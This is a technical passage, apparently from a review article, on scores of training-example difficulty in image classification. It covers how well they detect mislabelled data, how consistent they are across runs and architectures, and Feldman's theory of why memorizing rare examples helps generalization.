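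Each ranking flags as many pictures as there are planted labels, so for every planted label it misses, it flags one picture that Jiang and colleagues had not altered. With 12,500 planted labels and a rate of 95%, it misses 625 planted labels and flags 625 unaltered pictures. A few of those pictures may still be mislabelled, since CIFAR-10 has some labelling errors of its own. The random labels must have excluded each picture's original label. Otherwise about a tenth would have been correct by chance, and the rate could hardly have exceeded 90%.

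This is strong evidence that learning speed can reveal wrong labels, but random errors are the easiest to find because thousands of correctly labelled pictures conflict with them. Jiang and colleagues also knew how many labels to flag, which someone auditing a real dataset usually doesn't. They tested the proxies, not the C-score itself, which would have required retraining thousands of models on the corrupted data.

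### Planted labels and the variance of gradients

Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained a network until it fitted every training label, including the shuffled ones. They then compared the VoG scores of the two groups. The last column below divides the difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation:

| Dataset | Mean VoG of 10,000 images with shuffled labels (standard deviation) | Mean VoG of the other 40,000 (standard deviation) | Effect size |
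|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 (0.71) | 0.54 (0.46) | 0.54 |

For CIFAR-10, the calculation is

$$d = \frac{0.85 - 0.62}{\sqrt{\dfrac{40{,}000 \times 0.54^2 + 10{,}000 \times 0.75^2}{50{,}000}}} = \frac{0.23}{0.588} \approx 0.39$$

A t-test gave a p-value below 0.001 on both datasets, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that VoG distinguishes memorized examples from the rest. But the p-value is only the probability of a difference at least this large between the two averages if the true averages were equal. With 50,000 images, the standard error of the CIFAR-10 difference is about 0.008, so a difference of only 0.03, a twentieth of a standard deviation, would also have given a p-value below 0.001.

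How well VoG finds individual errors depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the means and standard deviations in the table, a random image with a shuffled label would have a higher VoG than a random image from the other group about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63% on CIFAR-100. Guessing would give 50%. Flagging every CIFAR-10 image with a score above 1.60 would find about 1,600 of the 10,000 shuffled labels, along with about 1,400 images from the other group.

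These estimates are rough because they assume bell curves. The published figures are probably raw scores, because class-normalised scores would average zero. Raw scores can't be negative, and the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means, so the real distributions probably have a long upper tail. VoG could work better or worse in that tail than the estimates suggest.

The two tests also had different designs, so their results don't show how much better learning speed is than VoG. Jiang and colleagues planted more wrong labels and counted how many they found, while Agarwal and colleagues compared averages. If the shuffling was uniform, about a tenth of the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels were still correct, which would slightly reduce the difference in VoG. A fair comparison would mean computing both scores from the same training run and counting the planted wrong labels among the same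 number of flagged images.

### What people choose as good and bad examples

Carlini and colleagues tested their five measures against human judgement. They had 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, assess over 100,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each person saw grids of nine random images from a single class, labelled with the class name. Some people picked the best image in each grid and others picked the worst. The researchers included questions with known answers, and removed the few people who got these wrong or answered at random.

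People's choices were correlated with all five measures, but only loosely. For example, about 25% of the MNIST digits that people chose as the worst were in the bottom tenth on the perturbation measure. Random choices would give 10%, and always choosing the lowest-scoring digit in the grid would give 61%, because 61% of random grids of nine contain at least one digit from the bottom tenth ($1 - 0.9^9$).

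Some of this looseness comes from disagreement among people. In a side study, Carlini and colleagues showed identical grids to 50 people. Agreement was 80% on the worst image but only 27% on the best, where chance is 11%. This is probably because a grid usually contains several equally good 7s but only one or two odd ones, so choosing the best one is nearly arbitrary. People seem to judge typicality mostly by whether anything is wrong with a picture, and to have no shared ranking of the rest.

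Human judgement is therefore a much better check on the outlier end of a ranking than on the typical end. People so rarely agree on which image is best that a score can't be expected to predict their choice.

The study also measured how well an image represents its class, which is different from how hard it is for a network. It couldn't distinguish wrong labels from unusual examples, because a picture that looks like a dress is an obvious choice for the worst image in a grid headed "shirt", whether it is a mislabelled dress or an odd shirt.

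### One low score with several possible causes

The main objection to difficulty scores is that they don't distinguish wrong labels from rare examples, even though the two call for different remedies. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* that a model can learn a rare example better if someone collects more data like it or gives it more weight in training. A wrong label has to be corrected, removed or given less weight instead. The paper calls the uncertainty about rare examples epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it, and the uncertainty about noisy ones aleatoric, meaning that more data wouldn't.

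Separating these cases requires a second measurement on which they differ. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, proposed measuring how soon a network forgets an example when it continues training on other data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly. For each example, record the learning time, which is the first epoch from which the network always gets it right.
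3. Continue training the same network on B, with the same training settings, and test it on the examples in A after every epoch.
4. For each example in A, record the first epoch from which the network never gets it right again. This is the second-split forgetting time.

If $\hat{y}_i^t$ is the network's prediction for example $i$ after $t$ epochs on B, the forgetting time is

$$\text{ssft}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^t \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \geq t^*\}$$

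Suppose the network classifies an example correctly after epochs 1, 2 and 4 on B and incorrectly after every other epoch. The example's forgetting time is 5, because the mistake at epoch 3 was temporary. An example that the network still classifies correctly at the end has no forgetting time.

Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning measure is similar but uses a smaller learning rate and measures how much the output has changed by the end. Toneva and colleagues' forgetting events occur while the example is still in the training set, so the network has repeated chances to relearn it, whereas in the second-split procedure the network never trains on the example again.

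On MNIST, Maini and colleagues plotted the learning and forgetting times together and looked at pictures from each corner of the plot:

| | Forgotten early | Forgotten late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Learned early | Apparently ambiguous digits | Simple, characteristic digits |
| Learned late | Mislabelled digits | Apparently atypical digits |

### Why networks forget wrong labels first

Maini and colleagues explain the difference between mislabelled and rare examples with a linear model that has two labels, +1 and −1. Each training step on B adds a positive multiple of $y_j x_j$ to the weights for every example $(x_j, y_j)$ in B. For an example $(x, y)$ in A, the model's score in favour of its label therefore changes by

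$$\sum_{j \in B} a_j \, y_j \, y \, (x_j \cdot x), \qquad a_j > 0$$

The product $x_j \cdot x$ is large and positive when the two examples belong to the same group, and close to zero when they don't. If $x$ is a mislabelled member of a common group, B contains many members of that group with the opposite label. Each of them makes the sum more negative, and the model soon returns to the true label. If $x$ belongs to a rare group with no members in B, the terms are small and their signs are random. The score then drifts in no consistent direction, though the model may eventually get the example wrong.

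Maini and colleagues also consider complex examples, which belong to groups that have a weaker signal and are harder to learn. B contains more members of these groups with the same label, so the model doesn't forget them. They prove that if training on B continues forever, the model forgets both the mislabelled and the rare example. Partway through, however, it has probably forgotten only the mislabelled one.

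The proof assumes that the mislabelled example comes from a common group and that B has no mislabelled or rare examples. The method therefore can't identify a mislabelled picture that is the only one of its kind, since nothing in B contradicts its label.

### How well second-split forgetting works

Maini and colleagues first used artificial data with known groups. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and never forgot the complex ones. They then tested each kind of difficulty on real images. When they gave wrong labels to 10% of CIFAR-10, the network learned many mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures at the same time. But while training on the second half of the data, it forgot the mislabelled ones quickly and never forgot a large fraction of the correctly labelled ones. They also combined MNIST with CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 pictures as the complex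 examples. Many correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures had the same learning times as mislabelled ones, but the forgetting times separated them well.

To test rare examples, they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. On average over 20 random versions of the dataset, learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. An auditor who flags pictures that the model forgets early is therefore unlikely to flag a picture merely because it comes from a small subclass. But even the smallest subclass has about 16 pictures in each half, so this experiment doesn't show what happens to a picture like the iron throne, which has no similar pictures.

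Maini and colleagues also measured how well each score detected deliberately mislabelled examples. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Learning time | Cumulative accuracy | Cumulative confidence | Forgetting events | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
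|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

In these figures, forgetting time beats the existing scores only on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, although the paper claims it does so on every dataset. On each of the other four datasets, cumulative accuracy or cumulative confidence does slightly better, and both require only ordinary training. Combining learning and forgetting times gives the best result on every dataset, though it is tied on MNIST. For someone who only wants to find wrong labels, forgetting time is therefore more useful alongside learning speed than in place of it.

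Scoring examples by forgetting events did worse than chance on three of the datasets. Maini and colleagues suspect, as Jiang and colleagues do, that networks learn the hardest examples too late to forget them often.

The method also works on text. Maini and colleagues trained BERT on one half of a set of film reviews and then on the other, and listed ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch. All ten were mislabelled. "Lacks depth", for example, was labelled "positive".

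A network can also forget correctly labelled examples early. In a network trained to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, the earliest forgotten pictures included correctly labelled aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The network had apparently relied on the background, and most of the other pictures linked blue with aeroplanes. Pictures forgotten early conflict with the rest of the data, and either a wrong label or a misleading background can cause that conflict.

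The result also depends on the learning rate used to train on B. If it is very low, the network can learn B without forgetting anything in A. If it is very high, training may break down and the network may forget everything. Maini and colleagues found that forgetting time was reliable at rates similar to those used for A. One run scores only half the dataset, so scoring the rest requires a second run with the halves swapped.

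### Separating noisy from rare examples with altered copies

D'souza and colleagues tried to separate rare examples from wrongly labelled ones while training on the whole dataset. They reasoned that extra information should help a network learn a rare example but not a wrong label. They provided this information through data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each picture.

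D'souza and colleagues built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the examples were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% were noisy, with shuffled labels. In one version, the atypical examples were the pictures with the lowest C-scores. In the other, they were random pictures that appeared once in the dataset, while each typical picture appeared twice. During training, the researchers ranked all examples by the probability that the network gave to each example's label.

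Without augmentation, the noisy and atypical examples overlapped heavily in this ranking and were indistinguishable by the end of training. When every picture was augmented, the atypical examples rose in the ranking, while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom until late in training, when they began to rise as the network memorized them. Targeted augmentation separated the two groups best. D'souza and colleagues augmented every example for three epochs, then only the 20% with the lowest probabilities at each epoch, and the groups stayed apart until the end of training.

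The plotted distributions support the idea that the groups respond differently to extra information, but D'souza and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels a person could find this way. Some CIFAR pictures with very low C-scores are mislabelled, so the atypical group also contains noise. In the other atypical group, a random picture that appears once instead of twice isn't unusual in any ordinary sense. On the C-score version of CIFAR-100, targeted augmentation gave a test accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 60.4% when every picture was augmented.

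### How the scores compare with current error detectors

Researchers have developed methods specifically for finding wrong labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two prominent ones, confident learning and area under the margin.

Confident learning uses predictions for held-out examples, as the C-score does, but needs only a few models. It divides the dataset into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.8 and a picture labelled "chair" has a cat probability of 0.9, the method counts the picture as a probable cat.

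Area under the margin needs only one training run. It is the network's raw score for an example's label minus the highest raw score for any other class, averaged over all training epochs. Correctly labelled examples tend to have positive averages, and mislabelled ones much lower averages.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many methods for finding wrong labels on image and tabular datasets, with both planted and naturally occurring errors. They flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the fraction of wrong labels they missed, which is one minus the detection rate that Jiang and colleagues used. Several of the methods use familiar scores, including cumulative confidence, cumulative accuracy and learning time.

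No method was best everywhere. The most reliable was a new variation on cumulative confidence, which averages the probability of every class over training and then compares the label with its strongest rival:

$$S = \max_{k \neq y} \ln \bar{p}_k - \ln \bar{p}_y$$

Here $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability of class $k$, and a higher $S$ means that the label is more suspicious. Suppose two pictures in a ten-class dataset both have an average probability of 0.3 for their label. For the first, the remaining 0.7 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, so $S$ is −1.35. For the second, one other class has 0.6, so $S$ is 0.69. Cumulative confidence gives both pictures the same score, but the second is more likely to be mislabelled, because the network gives another class a higher probability than the label. The first may be correctly labelled but hard to recognise.

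Pickler and colleagues also found that using predictions from models that had not trained on an example didn't consistently improve detection of wrong labels. Ordinary training was preferable for most methods other than confident learning. This suggests that the proxies that need little compute are adequate for finding wrong labels, and that retraining may not be worth the extra compute. However, the benchmark tested each held-out example on one model per epoch of training, while the C-score uses hundreds of models with training sets of different sizes, so this isn't a direct test of the C-score. The benchmark also concentrated on scores computed from a network's outputs during ordinary training, which leaves out VoG and second-split forgetting time.

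Detectors that use only a finished model are now almost as accurate as those that need extra training runs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning with a new method, the label-swap audit, on 5,000 training examples with human or planted errors. Confident learning had an AUC between 0.967 and 0.998, and the audit between 0.958 and 0.995. Confident learning was ahead by 0.02 to 0.03 on two sets of human labels with milder errors, but it needed four extra training runs. The audit was ahead when 60% of the labels were noisy. Both tended to underestimate the number of wrong labels. The audit's estimates were between 54% and 96% of the true number and confident learning's between 70% and 101%, so deciding how many examples to flag is still a problem.

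Most planted errors also leave out a mistake that matters for rare examples, the labelling of a rare class as a common one. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025 paper) reports that no existing way of adding wrong labels reproduces this mistake, and it introduces a method that moves labels only from smaller classes to larger ones. These errors are probably harder to find than random ones. If someone labels a rare orchid as a common flower, few correctly labelled orchids contradict the mistake, and a network that has hardly learned the rare class may predict the common one anyway. The picture would then look like an easy example with a correct label.

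## Agreement between scores, training runs and architectures

Every difficulty score comes from particular networks trained on a particular dataset. If a picture is hard for nearly all networks, researchers can compute its score once and publish it for others to reuse. But if difficulty depends on the network, the score may not apply to a different one.

### Agreement among Carlini and colleagues' measures

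Carlini and colleagues found strong overall correlations among their five measures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This suggests that the measures reflect a shared property, because there is no obvious reason why images that need large pixel changes to alter their predicted label should also be the ones that models recognise despite the noise added in private training. But the measures aren't fully independent. Agreement and confidence, for example, are computed from the same ensemble.

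The perturbation and fine-tuning measures correlate strongly on the three smaller datasets, somewhat unexpectedly. On ImageNet, the perturbation measure correlates most strongly with agreement and confidence. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet is a much harder task, so a model's confidence varies enough to indicate how far an image is from the decision boundary. On MNIST, models give a probability of 0.999 or higher to most digits, even mislabelled ones, so confidence is a poor guide to distance. The difference may also arise because only the ImageNet ensemble was made of different pretrained architectures. Two scores that agree on a small dataset may therefore agree less well on a large one.

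### The same score from different networks

Jiang and colleagues computed C-scores for CIFAR-10 with a small Inception network, then compared them with C-scores from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16. The Spearman correlations were all above 0.91. They caution that the agreement may be high because these networks are all convolutional and don't differ much from each other. Networks that differ more might disagree about which examples are hard, and they left newer attention-based architectures for future work.

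Even with a correlation of 0.91, the two networks' rankings can have many differences at the ends. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, more than a quarter of the pictures in one network's lowest tenth would be outside the other's.

Carlini and colleagues rejected learning order and gradient size because both varied between models. But learning speed was the best proxy Jiang and colleagues found, and several later scores use gradients.

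These findings conflict less than they seem to. Carlini and colleagues don't report how much the order of learning changed, and two orders can differ and still have a correlation of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues also averaged over all the epochs so far, which they found steadier than using a single epoch and more closely correlated with the C-score. According to their appendix, the learning speeds came from a ResNet-18 and the C-scores from Inception networks. The correlation of about 0.9 between the two measures is therefore direct evidence that the order of learning can carry over between architectures, at least between two convolutional ones.

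The stage of training probably affects how well gradient-based scores agree between networks. A finished network fits most of its training examples almost perfectly, so their loss gradients are close to zero and small differences between networks can change the examples' ranking. Later scores either measure the gradient earlier in training, when examples differ more, or combine many checkpoints. VoG also uses the gradient of a class score, which doesn't vanish when the loss does.

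### What VoG's small standard deviations show

Agarwal and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 networks from different random starts and computed the standard deviation of each picture's VoG across them. The average was only 0.00000000381, or 3.81 × 10⁻⁹, which they call negligible. But whether a ranking is stable depends on how this variation compares with the differences between pictures. If $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of one picture's score between runs and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the true scores between pictures, the expected correlation between two runs is

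$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If the spread between pictures is ten times the variation between runs, $r$ is 0.99 and the ranking hardly changes. If the two are equal, $r$ is only 0.5, however small both numbers are.

Agarwal and colleagues don't report the spread between pictures in this test, or say whether the scores are raw or normalised by class. In their experiment with shuffled labels, CIFAR-10 scores had standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.75. On that scale, a variation of 3.81 × 10⁻⁹ would be smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers networks usually compute with, which is implausible for networks trained from different random starts. The scores in the stability test were probably on a much smaller scale, so the figure doesn't show that the ranking is stable. Across five CIFAR-10 networks trained with different batch sizes, the average standard deviation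 was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,000 times larger. Batch size may have a large effect, or the scale may have changed again.

Agarwal and colleagues also plotted test error against VoG percentile for five networks and got similar curves. A high VoG therefore goes with a high error rate in every run, but the curves don't show whether the same pictures score high each time. Two runs could put different pictures in the top tenth and still have the same error rate there.

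### Forty runs of one network

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured the stability of rankings directly. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 40 times, for 160 epochs each, and computed eight scores for every training picture in every run:

- the average loss, the average accuracy and a version of area under the margin based on probabilities, all taken over the whole of training
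- the number of forgetting events, and the time from which the network always gets the picture right
- EL2N and GraNd at epoch 20, where GraNd is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights
- VoG.

Under most scoring methods, the scores of easy pictures varied less between runs than those of hard pictures. But easy pictures also have very similar scores, so a small change can move one past thousands of others in the ranking. Hard pictures have scores that are further apart, but they also vary more. As a result, most pictures had inconsistent ranks under every method, including VoG.

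Rankings still vary when scores are averaged over a few runs. Kwok and colleagues compared rankings from two sets of five runs. Depending on the score, the median picture moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. The upper end of the 95% interval was between 10% and 40%, so some pictures moved by up to 20,000 places. When they divided the dataset into an easier and a harder half, the two sets of runs disagreed on 5% to 20% of the pictures, compared with 50% for two random divisions.

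Disagreement between runs affects data pruning, which often discards every example on one side of a threshold. With 20% disagreement, the choice of five runs would determine whether 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are kept or discarded.

### How much the scores have in common

Kwok and colleagues next averaged each score over the 40 runs and compared the averages with each other and with Carlini and colleagues' published values for ensemble agreement and fine-tuning. Every pair had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, and ensemble agreement was the least similar to the rest. Carlini and colleagues had rejected two kinds of signal, when a network learns each example and gradient size, but scores based on these ranked examples much as the other scores did once averaged over many runs.

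Scores designed for unrelated purposes often correlate at 0.6 or 0.7, so a correlation of that size with a compute-intensive score is weak evidence that a new proxy is especially good. Kwok and colleagues' figures come from one network and one dataset, so typical correlations may differ for others.

Computing two scores from the same run can also make them look more alike. For closely related pairs, such as EL2N and GraNd, one score from a run predicted the other score from that run better than its 40-run average did. If a network happens to do poorly on a picture in one run, both scores will be unusually high, so part of their agreement comes from chance in that run.

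To find out whether the scores measure one kind of difficulty or several, Kwok and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between examples. The first combination accounted for about 85% of the variation and weighted every score almost equally. Ensemble agreement, fine-tuning, forgetting events and VoG each added a distinct direction of variation, and these directions together accounted for about 10%.

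The 85% partly reflects the choice of scores. Average loss, average accuracy and area under the margin all come from the same outputs, so including all three makes a shared component look larger. The analysis covers only training examples in their usual split. Kwok and colleagues suggest that difficulty for held-out examples may be a second dimension, which would fit the earlier finding that some examples are easy to fit but hard to predict without training on them.

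Combining the scores didn't reduce the noise. When Kwok and colleagues ranked pictures by the first component, the ranks varied between runs about as much as those of a typical single score. Averaging more runs is therefore more useful than averaging more scores from the same few runs.

### Pictures that reveal the architecture

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether scores differ more between architectures than between runs. They trained additional architectures 20 times each, including a ResNet-20 four times as wide, a deeper ResNet-34, a VGG-16 a quarter as wide and a shallower VGG-11. For each picture, they tested whether the average score differed between each pair of architectures. They borrowed this approach from genetics, where researchers test many positions in the genome one at a time for an association with a disease.

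For a picture with average scores $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$ on two architectures, each trained $n$ times, the test compares the difference with the variation between runs:

$$t = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{\sqrt{(v_A + v_B)/n}}$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances between runs. Suppose a picture's average score is 0.6 on one architecture and 0.5 on the other, with 20 runs of each. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, $t$ is about 16, which is very strong evidence of a difference. If the standard deviation is 0.1, $t$ is about 3.2, which would be significant in a single test but not after a strict correction for testing 50,000 pictures.

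Many pictures had significantly different scores between architectures in the corrected test. Replacing a ResNet with a VGG significantly changed the scores of more pictures than making a ResNet deeper did. Parameter count explained little of this, since some pairs of architectures of similar size also had clearly different scores. Area under the margin detected the differences best, probably because it varied least between runs.

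Kwok and colleagues could tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 using the scores of only eight pictures. They chose the pictures whose scores changed most reliably between the two architectures, fitted a simple classifier to those scores on 20 runs, and tested it on another 20. With most kinds of score, it identified every network correctly. A classifier using the eight pictures with the most stable scores did no better than guessing, and one using eight random pictures did worse than the first classifier.

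The sensitive pictures were visibly harder than the stable ones. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' correlations above 0.91, because two architectures can rank a dataset similarly overall and still consistently score particular hard pictures differently, and those are often the pictures an auditor wants to examine.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) compared more distant architectures. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate different parts of an image. Both had already been trained on ImageNet. The datasets were OCTDL, with 2,064 retinal scans from 820 patients, and CUB-200, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

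After each epoch, they recorded which training images the network classified correctly. They then fitted a forgetting curve to each image's record, starting from the epoch $t = 0$ at which the network first got it right:

$$P(\text{still correct after } t \text{ epochs}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A higher $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. The curve fits the records poorly because networks usually relearned an image soon after forgetting it, and fewer than 1% of images showed the steady loss the formula assumes. In practice, $\lambda$ mostly separates images the network forgot at least once from those it never forgot.

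An earlier version of the paper reported almost no correlation between runs, about 0.01, and concluded that methods relying on the difficulty of individual examples use a signal that doesn't replicate. Daga and Ramu later found that a programming error had caused this result. Changing the random seed also changed which images were in the training set and in what order, so their code, which matched images by position, was comparing different images. When they matched images from the same runs by file name, the correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

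They then trained ten networks of each kind on a fixed training set:

| Spearman correlation of $\lambda$ between two runs | OCTDL | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-18 runs | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Two DeiT-Small runs | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| One ResNet-18 run and one DeiT-Small run | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The correlation between architectures is low partly because single runs are noisy. A standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two correlations within architectures:

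$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.59}} \approx 0.58 \qquad \frac{0.19}{\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.37}} \approx 0.47$$

These are rough estimates of the correlation Daga and Ramu would find if they could average each architecture over unlimited runs. If architecture made no difference, both would be close to 1. The results therefore suggest that architectures share some of what makes an image difficult, but that a large part is specific to each architecture. The two networks also partly agreed about which images were most fragile. Of the 10% of images that one network forgot fastest, about 45% on OCTDL and 25% on CUB-200 were also in the other's top 10%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

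ResNet-18 trained for more epochs than DeiT-Small, but the difference persisted when Daga and Ramu cut all the records to the same length. On CUB-200, the two models also used different batch sizes, which may explain some of the difference. The figures aren't directly comparable with Jiang and colleagues' 0.91, which came from a different score and from networks trained from scratch.

Measurement noise can also look like a difference between training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, where researchers label a problem's difficulty by sampling a model's answers. With 32 answers per problem, the overlap between the problems selected in two separately trained models was 0.751, where 1 means identical selections. When the same model answered again, the overlap was only 0.798. Resampling one model therefore produced about 81% as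 much disagreement as comparing two separately trained models.

### Predicting C-scores from the picture alone

If difficulty were a property of the picture itself, a network should be able to learn to predict it. In *A Study on the Predictability of Sample Learning Consistency*, Raymond-Sáez, Hurtado and Soto (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict published C-scores from CIFAR-100 pictures. They trained on 80% of the pictures and tested on the other 20% and on CIFAR-10. One version predicted the score directly, another learned to rank pairs of pictures by score, and a third sorted pictures into ranges of scores.

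| Method | Spearman correlation on unseen CIFAR-100 pictures | Spearman correlation on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering pairs | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Predicting the score | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Sorting into 5 to 40 ranges | 0.30–0.34 | 0.10–0.14 |

Direct predictions of C-scores on CIFAR-100 were typically wrong by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If C-scores were spread evenly over that scale, always guessing the average would do about as well. Raymond-Sáez and colleagues conclude that the picture alone doesn't determine its C-score, and suggest that the score also depends on whether similar pictures share its label.

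That explanation fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that removing most of the regular pictures from CIFAR-10 made the remaining regular ones slower to learn. The C-score also depends on the label, which the predictors didn't see. The same picture of a cat has a high C-score if its label is "cat" and a very low one if its label is "chair". Transferring predictions to CIFAR-10 is harder still, because a picture of a lorry may be easy to classify among ten classes and hard among a hundred that include similar vehicles.

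The experiment is better evidence that predictions from images can't yet replace training runs than that appearance has little to do with difficulty. It tested only one kind of predictor, and the networks had only 40,000 examples to learn from. Their correlation of 0.44 means that they did learn something, perhaps to recognise clutter or an unusual viewpoint.

### How many runs to average

The number of runs depends on how noisy the score is, so the first step is to compute it in two or more runs and correlate the results. If single runs have a correlation of $r$, and their noise is independent, the expected correlation between two averages of $k$ runs each is

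$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

For the range of values that Daga and Ramu found within an architecture, this gives:

| Correlation between single runs | Averages of 5 runs | Averages of 10 runs | Averages of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Ten to twenty runs should therefore give a good overall ranking with scores this noisy. Five may be enough to compare large groups, such as the average difficulty of two classes, because individual errors largely cancel out. When a threshold is used to make decisions about individual pictures, many end up on the wrong side of it even at a correlation of 0.9.

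The ends of a ranking are more reliable than exact positions, and pictures near a cutoff are best treated as undecided. To find the hardest 5%, one can score each run separately and keep the pictures that fall in that group in most runs. If compute allows only one run, its ranking can still help choose which pictures a person should check first, but it is a poor basis for deleting data automatically.

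Scores used to explain which pictures are hard for a particular model should come from the same architecture and training procedure, since hard pictures are the most sensitive to both. When the purpose is to find wrong labels, a picture that scores badly on several architectures is a stronger candidate for checking than one that scores badly on only one, because a wrong label conflicts with the rest of the data whichever network is trained on it.

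Comparing two sets of scores only makes sense if they refer to the same pictures. Daga and Ramu recommend matching examples by identity and testing the code by correlating a run with itself, which should give exactly 1. Jiang and colleagues published the labels alongside their CIFAR scores because some software loads the pictures in a different order.

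## Whether memorizing rare examples improves generalisation

Memorizing the label of the iron throne photograph can help a network classify new photographs only if some of them resemble it, and a training set with one iron throne doesn't show how many will. Feldman's long-tail theory explains why a learner should memorize such examples anyway, and how much accuracy it can lose if it doesn't.

### The cost of ignoring examples seen once

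The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but together the rare ones make up a substantial part of the data. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance, and it may not be able to label one until it has trained on an example from it.

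In a training set of $n$ examples, some subpopulations appear only once. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, it will keep appearing in new data, so its label is worth learning. The label is almost useless if the subpopulation is far rarer than that. The learner can't distinguish these two cases from a single example.

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 pictures, and that 200 of them come from subpopulations seen only once, each with a true frequency of about 1/1,000. These subpopulations make up about 20% of new pictures, so failing on all of them lowers accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Suppose another 400 pictures also come from subpopulations seen only once, but each of these makes up just a millionth of all pictures. Fitting all 400 raises accuracy by only 0.04 points. A learner that knew the frequencies could safely ignore these 400, but one that doesn't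 has to treat all 600 alike, and does best to fit every one.

Feldman's main theorem generalizes this calculation. If $M_1$ is the number of examples seen once that the trained model gets wrong, then

$$\text{expected error} \geq \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[M_1], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a random subpopulation, and opt is the lowest expected error any learner could achieve. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so the fraction $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. In the example, $\tau_1$ is about 1/3,000, so 600 mistakes come to 20 percentage points of error. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

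The proof divides the error into mistakes on subpopulations that appear in the training set and mistakes on those that don't. The best learner fits every label it has seen and guesses the most likely label for each subpopulation it hasn't seen. A learner that gets a subpopulation in the training set wrong adds that subpopulation's expected frequency to its error.

Feldman estimates the size of the effect using a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of roughly 15%.

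However, a large number of examples seen once isn't enough to make memorization worthwhile. Feldman also proves that ignoring them raises the error only negligibly if no subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and every subpopulation either is common enough to appear many times or has a frequency of at most one in two million. Ignoring every example seen once would then raise the error by at most about 0.1 percentage points, even if there were hundreds of them.

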